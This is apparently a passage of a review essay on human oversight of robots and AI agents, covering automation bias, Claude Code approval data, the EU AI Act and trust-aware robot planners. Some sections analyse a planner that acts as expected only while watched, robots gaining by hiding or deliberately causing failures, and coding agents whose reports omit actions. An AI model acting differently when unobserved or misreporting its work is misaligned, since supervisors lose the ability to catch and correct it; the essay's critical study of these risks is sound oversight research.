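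The Tornado case shows how little protection human approval can give when people have a minute to decide and have learned to trust the machine. It isn't a clear case of automation bias, though, because that requires other evidence that should have corrected the machine's error, and the soldiers had few ways to discover that the classification was wrong. The inquiry found a fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment.

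The soldiers' case is also only a partial example of the feedback from trust to monitoring, because their trust came largely from training and doctrine and so could have been too high from their first day. A hospital could create the same problem by telling new supervisors that the robot never hits anyone.

### Wrong advice accepted and right advice refused

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement. If they had trusted the system more, they might not have fired.

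Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

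In the easier trials with AI advice, people could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to information about reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

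Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and greater knowledge of AI may have helped the cadets, but they can't confirm it. West Point chooses its students, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The public was also much worse at the task. Its members were right in 52% of practice trials, about as often as if they had guessed, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The cadets were right in 77%.

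Kahn and colleagues' figures probably don support their claim that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They report such rejections in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Each cadet had five easy trials, and about four-ninths of these came with AI advice, or roughly 524 trials for the whole group. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had agreed with the AI from the start. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" would be almost nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. In most of these, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

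To measure how often people reject good advice, the researchers would have to count only trials in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. The present figures don't show which error is more common. The Vincennes incident and the forecasting experiments are better evidence that people sometimes wrongly reject a machine's output.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

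Most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, too short to show how oversight changes over months of ordinary work. The AI company Anthropic has longer records from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its users. By default, users must approve each action (human in the loop), but they can instead let the agent act without asking and interrupt it when they want to (human on the loop).

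Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more frequent as well, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

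Automatic approval may have grown because users became complacent and, after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, stopped reading what the agent proposes to do. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each action. They let it work and step in when something goes wrong, so they interrupt it more often.

The interruptions are some evidence for Anthropic's view, since a user who had stopped paying attention altogether wouldn't interrupt. But the rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Users who have to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in automatic ones, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions that are automatic rose from 20%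 to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving actions. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the experienced group with a larger share of people who were willing to let it work alone from the start.

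Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). Anthropic used its Claude model to classify the reasons, so the percentages depend on how accurately it classified them.

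### When approval becomes a habit

A rule that someone must approve every action doesn't guarantee that the person examines each one. In the delivery example, the supervisor caught 90% of failures on the trips she checked. If she approved every trip but checked so inattentively that she caught only 5% of failures, 1.9% of trips would go wrong, more than when she checked one trip in five properly.

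Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people who approve a software agent's actions can miss most of the dangerous ones. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

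Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it used the experiment to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. The drop from 17% to 5% could come from fatigue or from a growing belief that the requests were safe, and Anthropic doesn't report how much the testers trusted the agent.

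In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval wear people out. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its automatic check protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

According to Anthropic, people in ordinary use approve 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Perhaps they save their attention for the decisions that matter most, since a bad plan can waste an hour and most individual actions are harmless. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at finding dangerous ones.

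### Telling complacency from sensible monitoring

The number of approvals or interruptions doesn't measure how well users oversee the agent. Suppose it makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 turns. New users interrupt 50 times and let 10 of the errors through. Experienced users interrupt 90 times but let 20 through, because most of their interruptions are about speed or a change of plan.

To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know which errors occurred and what users did about them.

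| Measurement | If users have become complacent | If users have moved to sensible monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that users stop before they do harm | The share falls with experience | The share stays the same or rises |
| Which actions users interrupt | Risky actions no more often than harmless ones | Mostly risky or mistaken actions |
| What happens when the agent becomes less reliable | Users go on checking as little as before | Users soon check more |

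Researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty. They would also have to look for errors that nobody noticed during the session, because users who miss more errors will report fewer.

Anthropic could partly answer this by adapting its experiment with the testers. It could randomly assign half of them to approve each action and the other half to watch the agent work without approving its actions, then plant the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command in both groups' sessions. If the watchers stopped the command more than 13.6% of the time, and before a real one would have done harm, moving from approval to monitoring would have improved oversight. Repeating the test with the same people after several months would show whether they got better or worse at stopping it.

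For now, the results of the experiment suggest that users may lose little protection by giving up approvals they barely read, but they don't show that watching works better. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the idea that a better agent needs less supervision, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's remaining errors the staff caught.

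Monitoring also requires enough time to act. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. A programmer may find a bad change an hour later and undo it, but the robot's supervisor may have two seconds before the robot reaches the patient with the walking frame. If she can't react that fast, she needs to approve the route in advance or have the robot stop by itself.

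### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment. A robot isn't high-risk merely because it moves by itself. If the delivery robot were high-risk, its supervisor would have to be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions, and stop it safely.

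The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The company that supplies the system must make this possible through measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system, which for the robot would be the hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

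Making supervisors aware of automation bias probably won't achieve much by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent the bias, and the West Point results are too uncertain to overturn that finding. Article 14's requirement that supervisors be able to notice abnormal behaviour could help more if it leads designers to build better displays and give earlier warnings. But the article doesn't say how many failures supervisors have to catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a training course without measuring whether supervisors use the button in time.

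Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but not the tendency to reject correct output. Kahn and colleagues note a similar emphasis in international statements on military AI. A hospital that focused too much on automation bias might train supervisors to distrust the robot so much that they stop it when it is right, for instance when it has detected a patient they can't see on the camera.

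Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

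## Can a robot help its supervisor trust it to the right degree?

Laws and training are meant to make supervisors more careful. Engineers have also tried changing the robot so that it asks for help with risky tasks, takes its supervisor's trust into account when it plans, or tells her more about what it is doing.

### Asking for help

Mangalindan and Srivastava studied whether their shelf-picking robot should act or ask for help when its supervisor has her own work to do. In their example, a person picks fruit in an orchard while supervising a robot that does the same. She picks less fruit whenever she deals with the robot.

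In the experiment, 11 college students supervised a simulated version of the robot. They also had to keep a mouse cursor on a moving ball for a total of five seconds per trial. The robot succeeded on 96% of its attempts when it had a clear path to the item and 75% when an obstacle was in the way. It asked for help at random, in 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. The team earned 3 points when the robot collected an item by itself, 1 point when the robot asked for help, and nothing if the supervisor interrupted. The team lost 4 points if the robot failed.

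Participants rated their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale after each of 60 trials. The average was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.60 after it failed and 6.17 after the participant interrupted it. People may have interrupted when their trust was already low, so the last figure doesn't show that interrupting lowers trust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a linear model to the ratings, similar to the one for the search robots:

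next trust = 0.92 × current trust + effect of the latest event.

The estimated effect of the robot asking for help with a hard task was +0.52, and the paper concludes that asking can increase trust. But the model first subtracts 8% of the supervisor's current trust, so asking raises trust only if trust starts below 6.5. The table shows the model's predictions for a supervisor whose trust is 7, close to the average in the experiment.

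| Event | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeds at a hard task | 7.22 |
| The robot asks for help with a hard task | 6.96 |
| The robot asks for help with an easy task | 6.70 |
| The supervisor interrupts | 6.32 |
| The robot fails at a hard task | 6.01 |

For this supervisor, asking for help avoids most of the loss that a failure would cause, but it doesn't build trust.

Asking also gave people time to finish with the ball, because the robot stopped and waited. The estimated benefit was small. Tracking scores were about 2 points out of 100 higher in three of the model's four situations and about 2 points lower in the fourth.

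The second task had a clearer effect on interruptions. People interrupted the robot at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment without the ball, and Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that divided attention explains the difference. In their model of hard tasks, a supervisor whose trust is 7 and whose engagement with the ball is 9 out of 10 has a 91% chance of letting the robot continue. That chance falls to 85% if her trust is 3 points lower, and to 75% if her engagement is 3 points lower instead. A robot that estimated trust from a lack of interruptions could therefore overestimate how much a busy supervisor trusts it.

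Mangalindan and Srivastava used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help. Before each task, the robot predicts the points it would earn over the next five tasks, takes the first step of the best plan, and then plans again. This is called model predictive control. The robot never asks for help with easy tasks, but it asks with a hard one if the supervisor's engagement with the ball is low or she doesn't trust the robot enough. The more absorbed she is in the ball, the less trust the robot needs before it goes ahead, because she is less likely to stop it.

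This is a sensible way to win points, but a hospital robot that followed the same rule would take the most risks when its supervisor was distracted, such as during a phone call. The result also depends heavily on the scoring. If nobody interrupts, an attempt at a hard task earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point for asking for help. If a failure lost the robot more than 5 points instead of 4, asking would earn more on average even with a supervisor who never interrupted. A robot that could injure a patient should probably ask for help with a risky manoeuvre however much its supervisor trusts it.

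Five participants then worked with this robot and with one that never asked. Their median score was 65.75 with the robot that asked and 57 with the other. They interrupted the robot that asked 16 times and the other 23 times, but the robot that asked also made fewer attempts, so there was less to interrupt. Mangalindan and Srivastava report no significance test. The robot estimated trust from people's actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether its requests changed how much they trusted it.

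### Planning around trust that the robot can't see

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a method for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions the robot can take, what it can observe, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and how much reward the robot earns. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it as it observes more. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

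In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) applied this method to the same shelf-picking task, without the ball. The hidden state was the supervisor's trust, which could be high or low. Using data from 33 people, they estimated that supervisors let the robot continue with a hard task 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low.

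These estimates show how a robot could learn about trust from an interruption. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.82 that trust is high, which was the estimate for the start of the experiment, and the supervisor then interrupts a hard task. An interruption has a 6% chance if trust is high and a 57% chance if it is low. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls to

(0.82 × 0.06) ÷ (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) = 0.32,

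before allowing for any effect of the interruption on trust itself.

In the best policy that Mangalindan and colleagues found, the robot never asks for help with easy tasks, and it attempts a hard one only if its belief that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. They say that when trust is low, the policy builds trust by asking and avoids interruptions. But a robot that maximized only its score on the present task would use the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt earns 1.25 points on average and asking earns 1, so an attempt is worthwhile if the supervisor is at least 80% likely to allow it. The supervisor's estimated chance of allowing an attempt is 94% when trust is high and 43% when trust is low, so it reaches 80% at a belief of about 0.73.

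The evidence that asking for help repairs trust is also weak. When trust was low, asking for help with a hard task restored it with an estimated probability of 0.13, but the stated uncertainty was 0.17. A failed or interrupted attempt restored it with a probability of 0.12. Asking was better at preserving high trust. The estimated probability of losing high trust was zero after a request for help with a hard task, compared with one in three after a failed or interrupted attempt.

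Chen and colleagues had earlier used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to plan a table-clearing robot's actions. Mangalindan and colleagues describe their approach as scheduling tasks so that the human intervenes less. A delivery robot might do this by carrying linen first and blood samples later, once its supervisor has seen it succeed. But their estimates suggest that easy successes do little for a supervisor who already distrusts the robot. In their model, success at an easy task never turned low trust into high trust, while success at a hard one did so with a probability of 0.64.

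In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both the trust-aware robot and one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Their average trust, measured by a questionnaire afterwards, was also higher for the trust-aware robot, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

The 15-point gap is much larger than the model predicts. By its estimates, the robot that never asked for help should score about 76 on average, and the trust-aware robot no more than about 79. Supervisors may have interrupted the robot that never asked more than before, and chance may have helped the trust-aware one. The comparison also can't show that estimating trust helped, because the other robot never asked for help at all. A fairer comparison would use a robot that asks for help with a fixed share of hard tasks, regardless of how much the supervisor trusts it.

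### Planning around whether anyone is watching

A supervisor can also object to a robot's behaviour because she misunderstands the situation. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, consider a robot whose map differs from its supervisor's. The robot can follow the route she expects, or a more efficient one that looks wrong to her. If she is watching when it takes the more efficient route, she may stop it.

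In their planner, the chance that the supervisor monitors the robot depends on how much she trusts it. The planner uses an ordinary Markov decision process because the robot gets her trust level from a questionnaire, so no part of the state is hidden. Trust has four levels, and an expected route raises it by one. An unexpected route can lower trust if she sees it, but if she isn't watching and the robot reaches its goal, her trust rises by one level.

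In the experiment, participants supervised the robot for 10 rounds. In each round, they could watch it or earn extra points by labelling pictures. The estimated chance that they would watch was 72% at the lowest level of trust, and 64%, 52% and 23% at the next three levels. The robot's best policy was usually to follow the route the supervisor expected at the two lower levels and the most efficient route at the two higher ones.

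An invented example shows why the robot changes its behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot takes 12 minutes by the main corridor, which its supervisor expects, and 6 minutes through the kitchen, which she doesn't. If she sees it heading for the kitchen, she stops it and the trip takes 20 minutes. At the lowest level of trust, the kitchen route takes

0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 20 = 16.1 minutes

on average, so the robot keeps to the corridor. At the highest level, it takes

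0.77 × 6 + 0.23 × 20 = 9.2 minutes,

so the robot uses the kitchen. It has behaved as she expected until she stopped looking, and then started doing something that she would have prevented.

In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, this did no harm, because the robot's map was correct and the lower-cost route worked. Participants' average trust in the last round was 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose its route at random and 0.39 with one that always took the lowest-cost route. The trust-aware robot's average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for one that always took the expected route. But much of that difference probably comes from one map, where the expected route cost 500 and the lowest-cost route cost 19.

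The researchers also excluded anyone who had monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, because these people hadn't seen enough of its behaviour. That was reasonable for comparing the robots, but the results leave out the people least likely to notice if the robot took advantage of their trust.

Zahedi and colleagues recognize that a robot can be wrong about its task. They suggest a large penalty for failures that happen when nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't encourage complete trust it hasn't earned. Suppose the kitchen route has a 5% chance of an accident that costs 300 minutes, and the supervisor would prevent it if she were watching. At the highest level of trust, the average cost becomes

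0.77 × (6 + 0.05 × 300) + 0.23 × 20 = 20.8 minutes,

and the robot goes back to the corridor.

This works only if the robot knows that the kitchen is dangerous. It also doesn't give the robot a reason to correct a supervisor who trusts it too much.

### Rewarding calibrated trust

A robot rewarded for high trust would have an incentive to hide its failures. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of its trips, but its supervisor believes it succeeds on 98%. If it told her about a failure she had missed, her estimate might fall to 92%, which is more accurate but would reduce the robot's reward.

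A designer could instead penalize the gap between her trust and the robot's reliability:

reward = value of the completed task − *w* × |trust − reliability|,

where *w* sets the importance of calibration. Reporting the failure would now reduce the gap from 0.08 to 0.02, so the robot would gain by being honest. None of the planners above used this objective. Mangalindan's robots maximized points, and the robot that Zahedi and colleagues designed minimized costs.

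Penalizing the gap between trust and reliability could also lead the robot to fail on purpose. If a supervisor's trust is 0.70 and the robot's reliability is 0.95, the robot could close the gap by lowering its reliability. The designer would have to penalize failures heavily enough to outweigh any benefit from doing this. The robot would also need a good estimate of its own reliability on the kind of trip it was making. If a faulty sensor kept it from detecting its failures, it would encourage the supervisor to trust it too much and still receive a perfect calibration score.

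### Explaining unexpected behaviour

The robot in the kitchen could also have told its supervisor why it was there. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of explanation with 82 people, most of them university students. Each played a virtual military mission in which a four-legged robot led the way to a supply drop. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, as planned. In the mission itself, it left the planned route before the river came into view.

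The robot gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it turned silently. The researchers also varied the outcome, so some participants arrived two minutes early, while others learned that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 four times during the mission. The ratings fell after the silent turn but stayed stable after the explained one, leaving a difference of 1.2 points. The difference was still 0.8 points at the end. The updates didn't measurably increase participants' workload or make them worse at a second task, counting barrels that might be bombs.

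The high-transparency robot spoke throughout the mission, so both its voice and the explanation might have helped. Kox and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the updates made no difference in training, when everything went to plan. Another limitation is that participants were the robot's teammates and had to follow it. A supervisor with a stop button might ask for more evidence before letting it continue.

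After people learned how the mission had ended, those who had succeeded gave ratings 1.6 points higher than those who had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to reduce the effect of failure, but they found no evidence that it did.

Stable trust is good if the detour is sound, but in half the missions the robot was wrong about the crossing, and its explanation supported trust before anyone knew that. To improve calibration, an explanation would have to help people tell a good detour from a bad one. For example, the robot could have added that it hadn't checked whether the riverbed would bear their weight. Researchers could then test whether supervisors stopped more of the bad detours without stopping more of the good ones.

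### Warning people when their trust is too high

Another approach is to estimate the gap between trust and trustworthiness while people work and warn them when it gets too large. Ding and colleagues tried this with the chatbot described earlier, which 15 people used for hiring, financial or legal tasks. If the software estimated that a person trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If it estimated too little trust, it displayed a message saying that the chatbot generally performed well and that the person could rely on it.

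The software couldn't detect the chatbot's errors. A hidden observer chose when to make the chatbot's answers worse and rated how serious each flaw was. The estimate of trustworthiness fell as soon as the observer entered the rating, before the participant had seen the answer. Some of the recorded overtrust therefore lasted only until the participant had a chance to react.

Even with this help, warnings had little effect. A warning on its own left the estimate of trust unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions when the software detected overtrust. The estimate depended mostly on whether people accepted the chatbot's answers, so most people probably kept accepting or rejecting answers as before. They may have read the answers more carefully, but the estimate would not reflect that.

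Correcting the chatbot's answer worked better, narrowing the gap all six times the observer tried it during overtrust. But the gap narrowed because the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose, and in three of the six cases the estimate of the person's trust rose too. For the delivery robot, this would be like repairing the faulty sensor instead of warning the supervisor about it. A repair is often the better response, but it doesn't teach her when to be careful.

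The warnings could also push people in the wrong direction. The software classed every participant as undertrusting at the start because the chatbot had scored high on a general test of knowledge. The message for undertrusting participants encouraged them to rely on the chatbot more, although nobody had yet measured how well it did their task.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

In Kox's experiment, the researchers wrote the robot's explanation in advance. A robot that uses a language model could write its own, and a supervisor who had been looking elsewhere might have little other information about what happened. Software agents already write such reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the final messages that coding agents sent to their users with automatic logs of what the agents had done.

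The data covered 5,851 sessions from real software projects, with 355,942 actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. The reports mentioned only about 9% of these actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work, so a user couldn't have spotted the bad sessions by how much the report left out.

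The 9% makes the reports look worse than they are, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each statement in a report to at most one action. If an agent read 30 files and then wrote "I reviewed the payment code", at least 29 of those actions would count as missing, even though most users wouldn't want all 30 listed. Similarly, a robot's supervisor needs to know that it braked hard in front of a patient, but not about every turn of its wheels.

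The share of an agent's important actions that its report mentions would be a more useful measure than the share of all its actions. The logs contain 1,148 commands that matched a pattern for irreversible changes, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report that mentioned only those commands could be more useful than one that listed half the files the agent had read.

The further an agent's actions departed from its original plan, the more closely its report also resembled that plan. If the same were true of the delivery robot, its reports would be least reliable on trips when it improvised. But the researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the agents claimed to have done things they hadn't.

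They also tried to measure false claims directly, using a language model to judge whether the logs supported what the agents had written. A human coder checked 99 of the model's judgements and rejected 37 claims that it had accepted, so they drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The same model helped to match claims with actions. If it also accepted too many matches, the reports may have covered even less than 9%.

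A supervisor could avoid some of these problems if the report came from the robot's sensor and motor logs, through software that the robot's language model couldn't edit. The designer would still have to choose which events to include, and if a sensor missed the patient, the logs wouldn't show the near miss. But the robot could no longer omit a hard stop because the stop didn't fit an account of a successful delivery.

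### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these methods aim to calibrate trust, but a supervisor can have an accurate opinion of the robot and still miss most of its failures. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and fails on 20, with 15 failures on the 100 trips through crowded corridors and 5 on the 900 trips through quiet ones. Two supervisors each have time to check 100 trips, and each catches 90% of the failures on the trips she checks.

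The first supervisor correctly believes that 2% of trips fail but doesn't know which trips are risky, so she checks trips at random and catches 1.8 failures on average. The second thinks every trip is twice as risky as it is, so she believes that 4% fail. But she knows that the trips through crowded corridors are the risky ones, and she catches 13.5 failures by checking all 100 of them. She catches more than seven times as many failures as the first supervisor, even though by the usual measure she undertrusts the robot and the first supervisor is calibrated.

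A defender of calibration could reply that the first supervisor is calibrated only on average. She thinks the crowded trips have a 2% chance of failure when the real chance is 15%. Lee and See's idea of specificity already covers this, since they wanted trust to match what a system can do in a particular function or at a particular time. Ding and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their chatbot, arguing that calibration should work with the evidence about a system instead of subtracting one overall score from another.

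That reply is convincing, but it doesn't fully defend the first supervisor's rival, who is wrong about both kinds of trip and still checks the right ones. She only has to rank the trips correctly to decide where to look, but the size of her estimates matters when she decides how much time to spend checking. If she thought the quiet trips were eight times as risky as they are, she would believe that 4.4% of them fail and start checking linen deliveries on those trips, which isn't worth her time.

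A stronger objection is that calibrating trust can leave a bad robot unrepaired. If the robot often bumps into people and the hospital tells everyone, trust will fall to the right level but patients will still get hurt. A defender can answer that the hospital can have the robot repaired and also tell people accurately how it behaves. Until the repair, the supervisor needs to know to watch it closely, and the hospital needs to know to take it off the ward.

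Accurate trust also doesn't guarantee attention, as the experiment with the moving ball suggests. A supervisor may know which trips are risky and still be on the phone when one goes wrong. So researchers who test a robot that asks for help, explains itself or issues warnings should count the failures supervisors catch and the time supervisors spend checking. Trust ratings can then help explain the failures supervisors miss. If a supervisor knew a trip was risky but was too busy to watch it, she needs fewer robots to supervise, and a better explanation from the robot won't help.

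## Do people trust a robot more when told that a human is involved?

A patient who meets a hospital delivery robot can't stop it or see through its camera, but the hospital could put a sign on it saying that a trained person is watching. Most of the evidence about such assurances concerns decisions about things like permits and care plans, not physical robots. People usually prefer a human to be involved in those decisions, though sometimes only slightly. An experiment with a physical robot found no such preference.

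### A robot that people believed someone was controlling

For *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) invited 33 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Participants imagined they were checking on a friend's home. A Pepper robot asked them to show identification, put out food and water for the cat, solve a Sudoku puzzle and dance. A person in another room controlled Pepper throughout, but the researchers told 16 participants that it was acting by itself and 17 that someone was controlling it.

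Afterwards, participants rated Pepper on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, with scores up to 7. The researchers also recorded whether people went along with the robot's requests.

| Measure | Believed Pepper was autonomous | Believed a person controlled it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.038 |
| Capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |
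| Showed identification | 81% | 71% | 0.69 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 81% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Played Sudoku | 88% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Asked for help with Sudoku | 63% | 76% | 0.46 |
| Danced | 44% | 47% | 1.00 |

Only the difference in sincerity was statistically significant, and it favoured the supposedly autonomous robot. Fallahi and colleagues didn't correct for running several tests. If people's beliefs about who controlled Pepper had no effect, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for the four trust ratings would raise the p-value for sincerity to 0.15.

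The other results don't rule out an effect of the belief. With 16 or 17 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The share of people who showed identification would have had to fall from 81% to about a third for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Fallahi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may do what a robot asks in a short experiment because they see complying as their role.

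Even a real difference in sincerity ratings might have little to do with whether people would rely on the robot. One of the questionnaire's words for sincerity is "genuine". Someone who thinks a person in the next room is choosing Pepper's words could reasonably call the robot less genuine and still trust its advice about the cat.

Participants who believed that a person controlled Pepper also visited the control room at the start, and the controller came in five times to adjust the robot and announce that it was ready. The other group saw neither the control room nor these check-ups. The check-ups were meant to make the story convincing, but they may also have made Pepper seem unable to complete a Sudoku puzzle without a technician's help.

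By chance, the group with the visible controller also scored higher on conscientiousness (85.3 compared with 69.8, p = 0.014). Conscientious people may follow instructions more readily, which could have hidden a drop in compliance. Conscientiousness is less likely to explain the difference in sincerity, because no personality trait was significantly related to any of the trust ratings, but a sample of 33 people is too small to rule it out.

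Remote control is also different from supervision. One group believed that Pepper was acting alone, and the other believed that a person was operating it. Neither group believed that Pepper was acting by itself while someone watched and could stop it, which is what the hospital's sign would mean. A better test would add a third group that believed this and have a technician make the same five visits in all three groups.

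### Assurances about care plans and permits

Assuring people that humans are involved has raised trust in other settings. In an online experiment about nursing care, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that people trusted care plans prepared with the help of AI more when they were assured that humans were still in the decision loop (*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, 2021). A professional has time to correct a care plan before anyone acts on it, but a robot's supervisor may not have time to step in before the robot acts.

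People seem to care about human involvement even when it comes long before the decision. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants trusted an AI's decisions more if people had trained it than if the training was automated. How the AI had been trained made no difference when a human made the decision. Some participants doubted the humans too, and one remarked that data scientists "can make errors because they are human".

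Patients also care about human oversight. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which oversight by health professionals was one of the four facts that most influenced people's willingness to use an AI device. The others were regulatory approval, how well the device performs, and what it adds to existing care.

In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about documents for clinical trials, trust was lowest when AI worked without humans and highest when humans worked without AI. Telling people that a human is involved may therefore restore some of the trust lost through automation. A patient might likewise trust a supervised delivery robot more than an unsupervised one, but still less than the porter it replaced.

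These studies don't show how much human involvement matters compared with other features. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK chose between pairs of imaginary systems for processing permits. One task concerned work visas and the other parking permits. The parking task had two versions, one in which officials had little discretion and one in which they had a lot.

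The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
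| An application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| An application costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Applicants can't appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Human involvement helped a little, but accuracy, cost and the right to appeal mattered much more. The 4-point gain for visas was the only effect of human involvement that was statistically significant at the 5% level in the researchers' tables. So the evidence that people preferred limited human involvement where officials had wide discretion is tentative. If they did prefer it, they may have worried that officials would be inconsistent or play favourites.

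The size of these effects depends partly on the ranges that Horvath and colleagues chose. A jump from £10 to £1,000 would make almost any other feature look unimportant. Their description of human involvement may also have made it look less important than it is. Even the systems in which the algorithm made 100% of the decision included a person ("an administrator processes the application"), so people never chose between a system with a person in it and one without.

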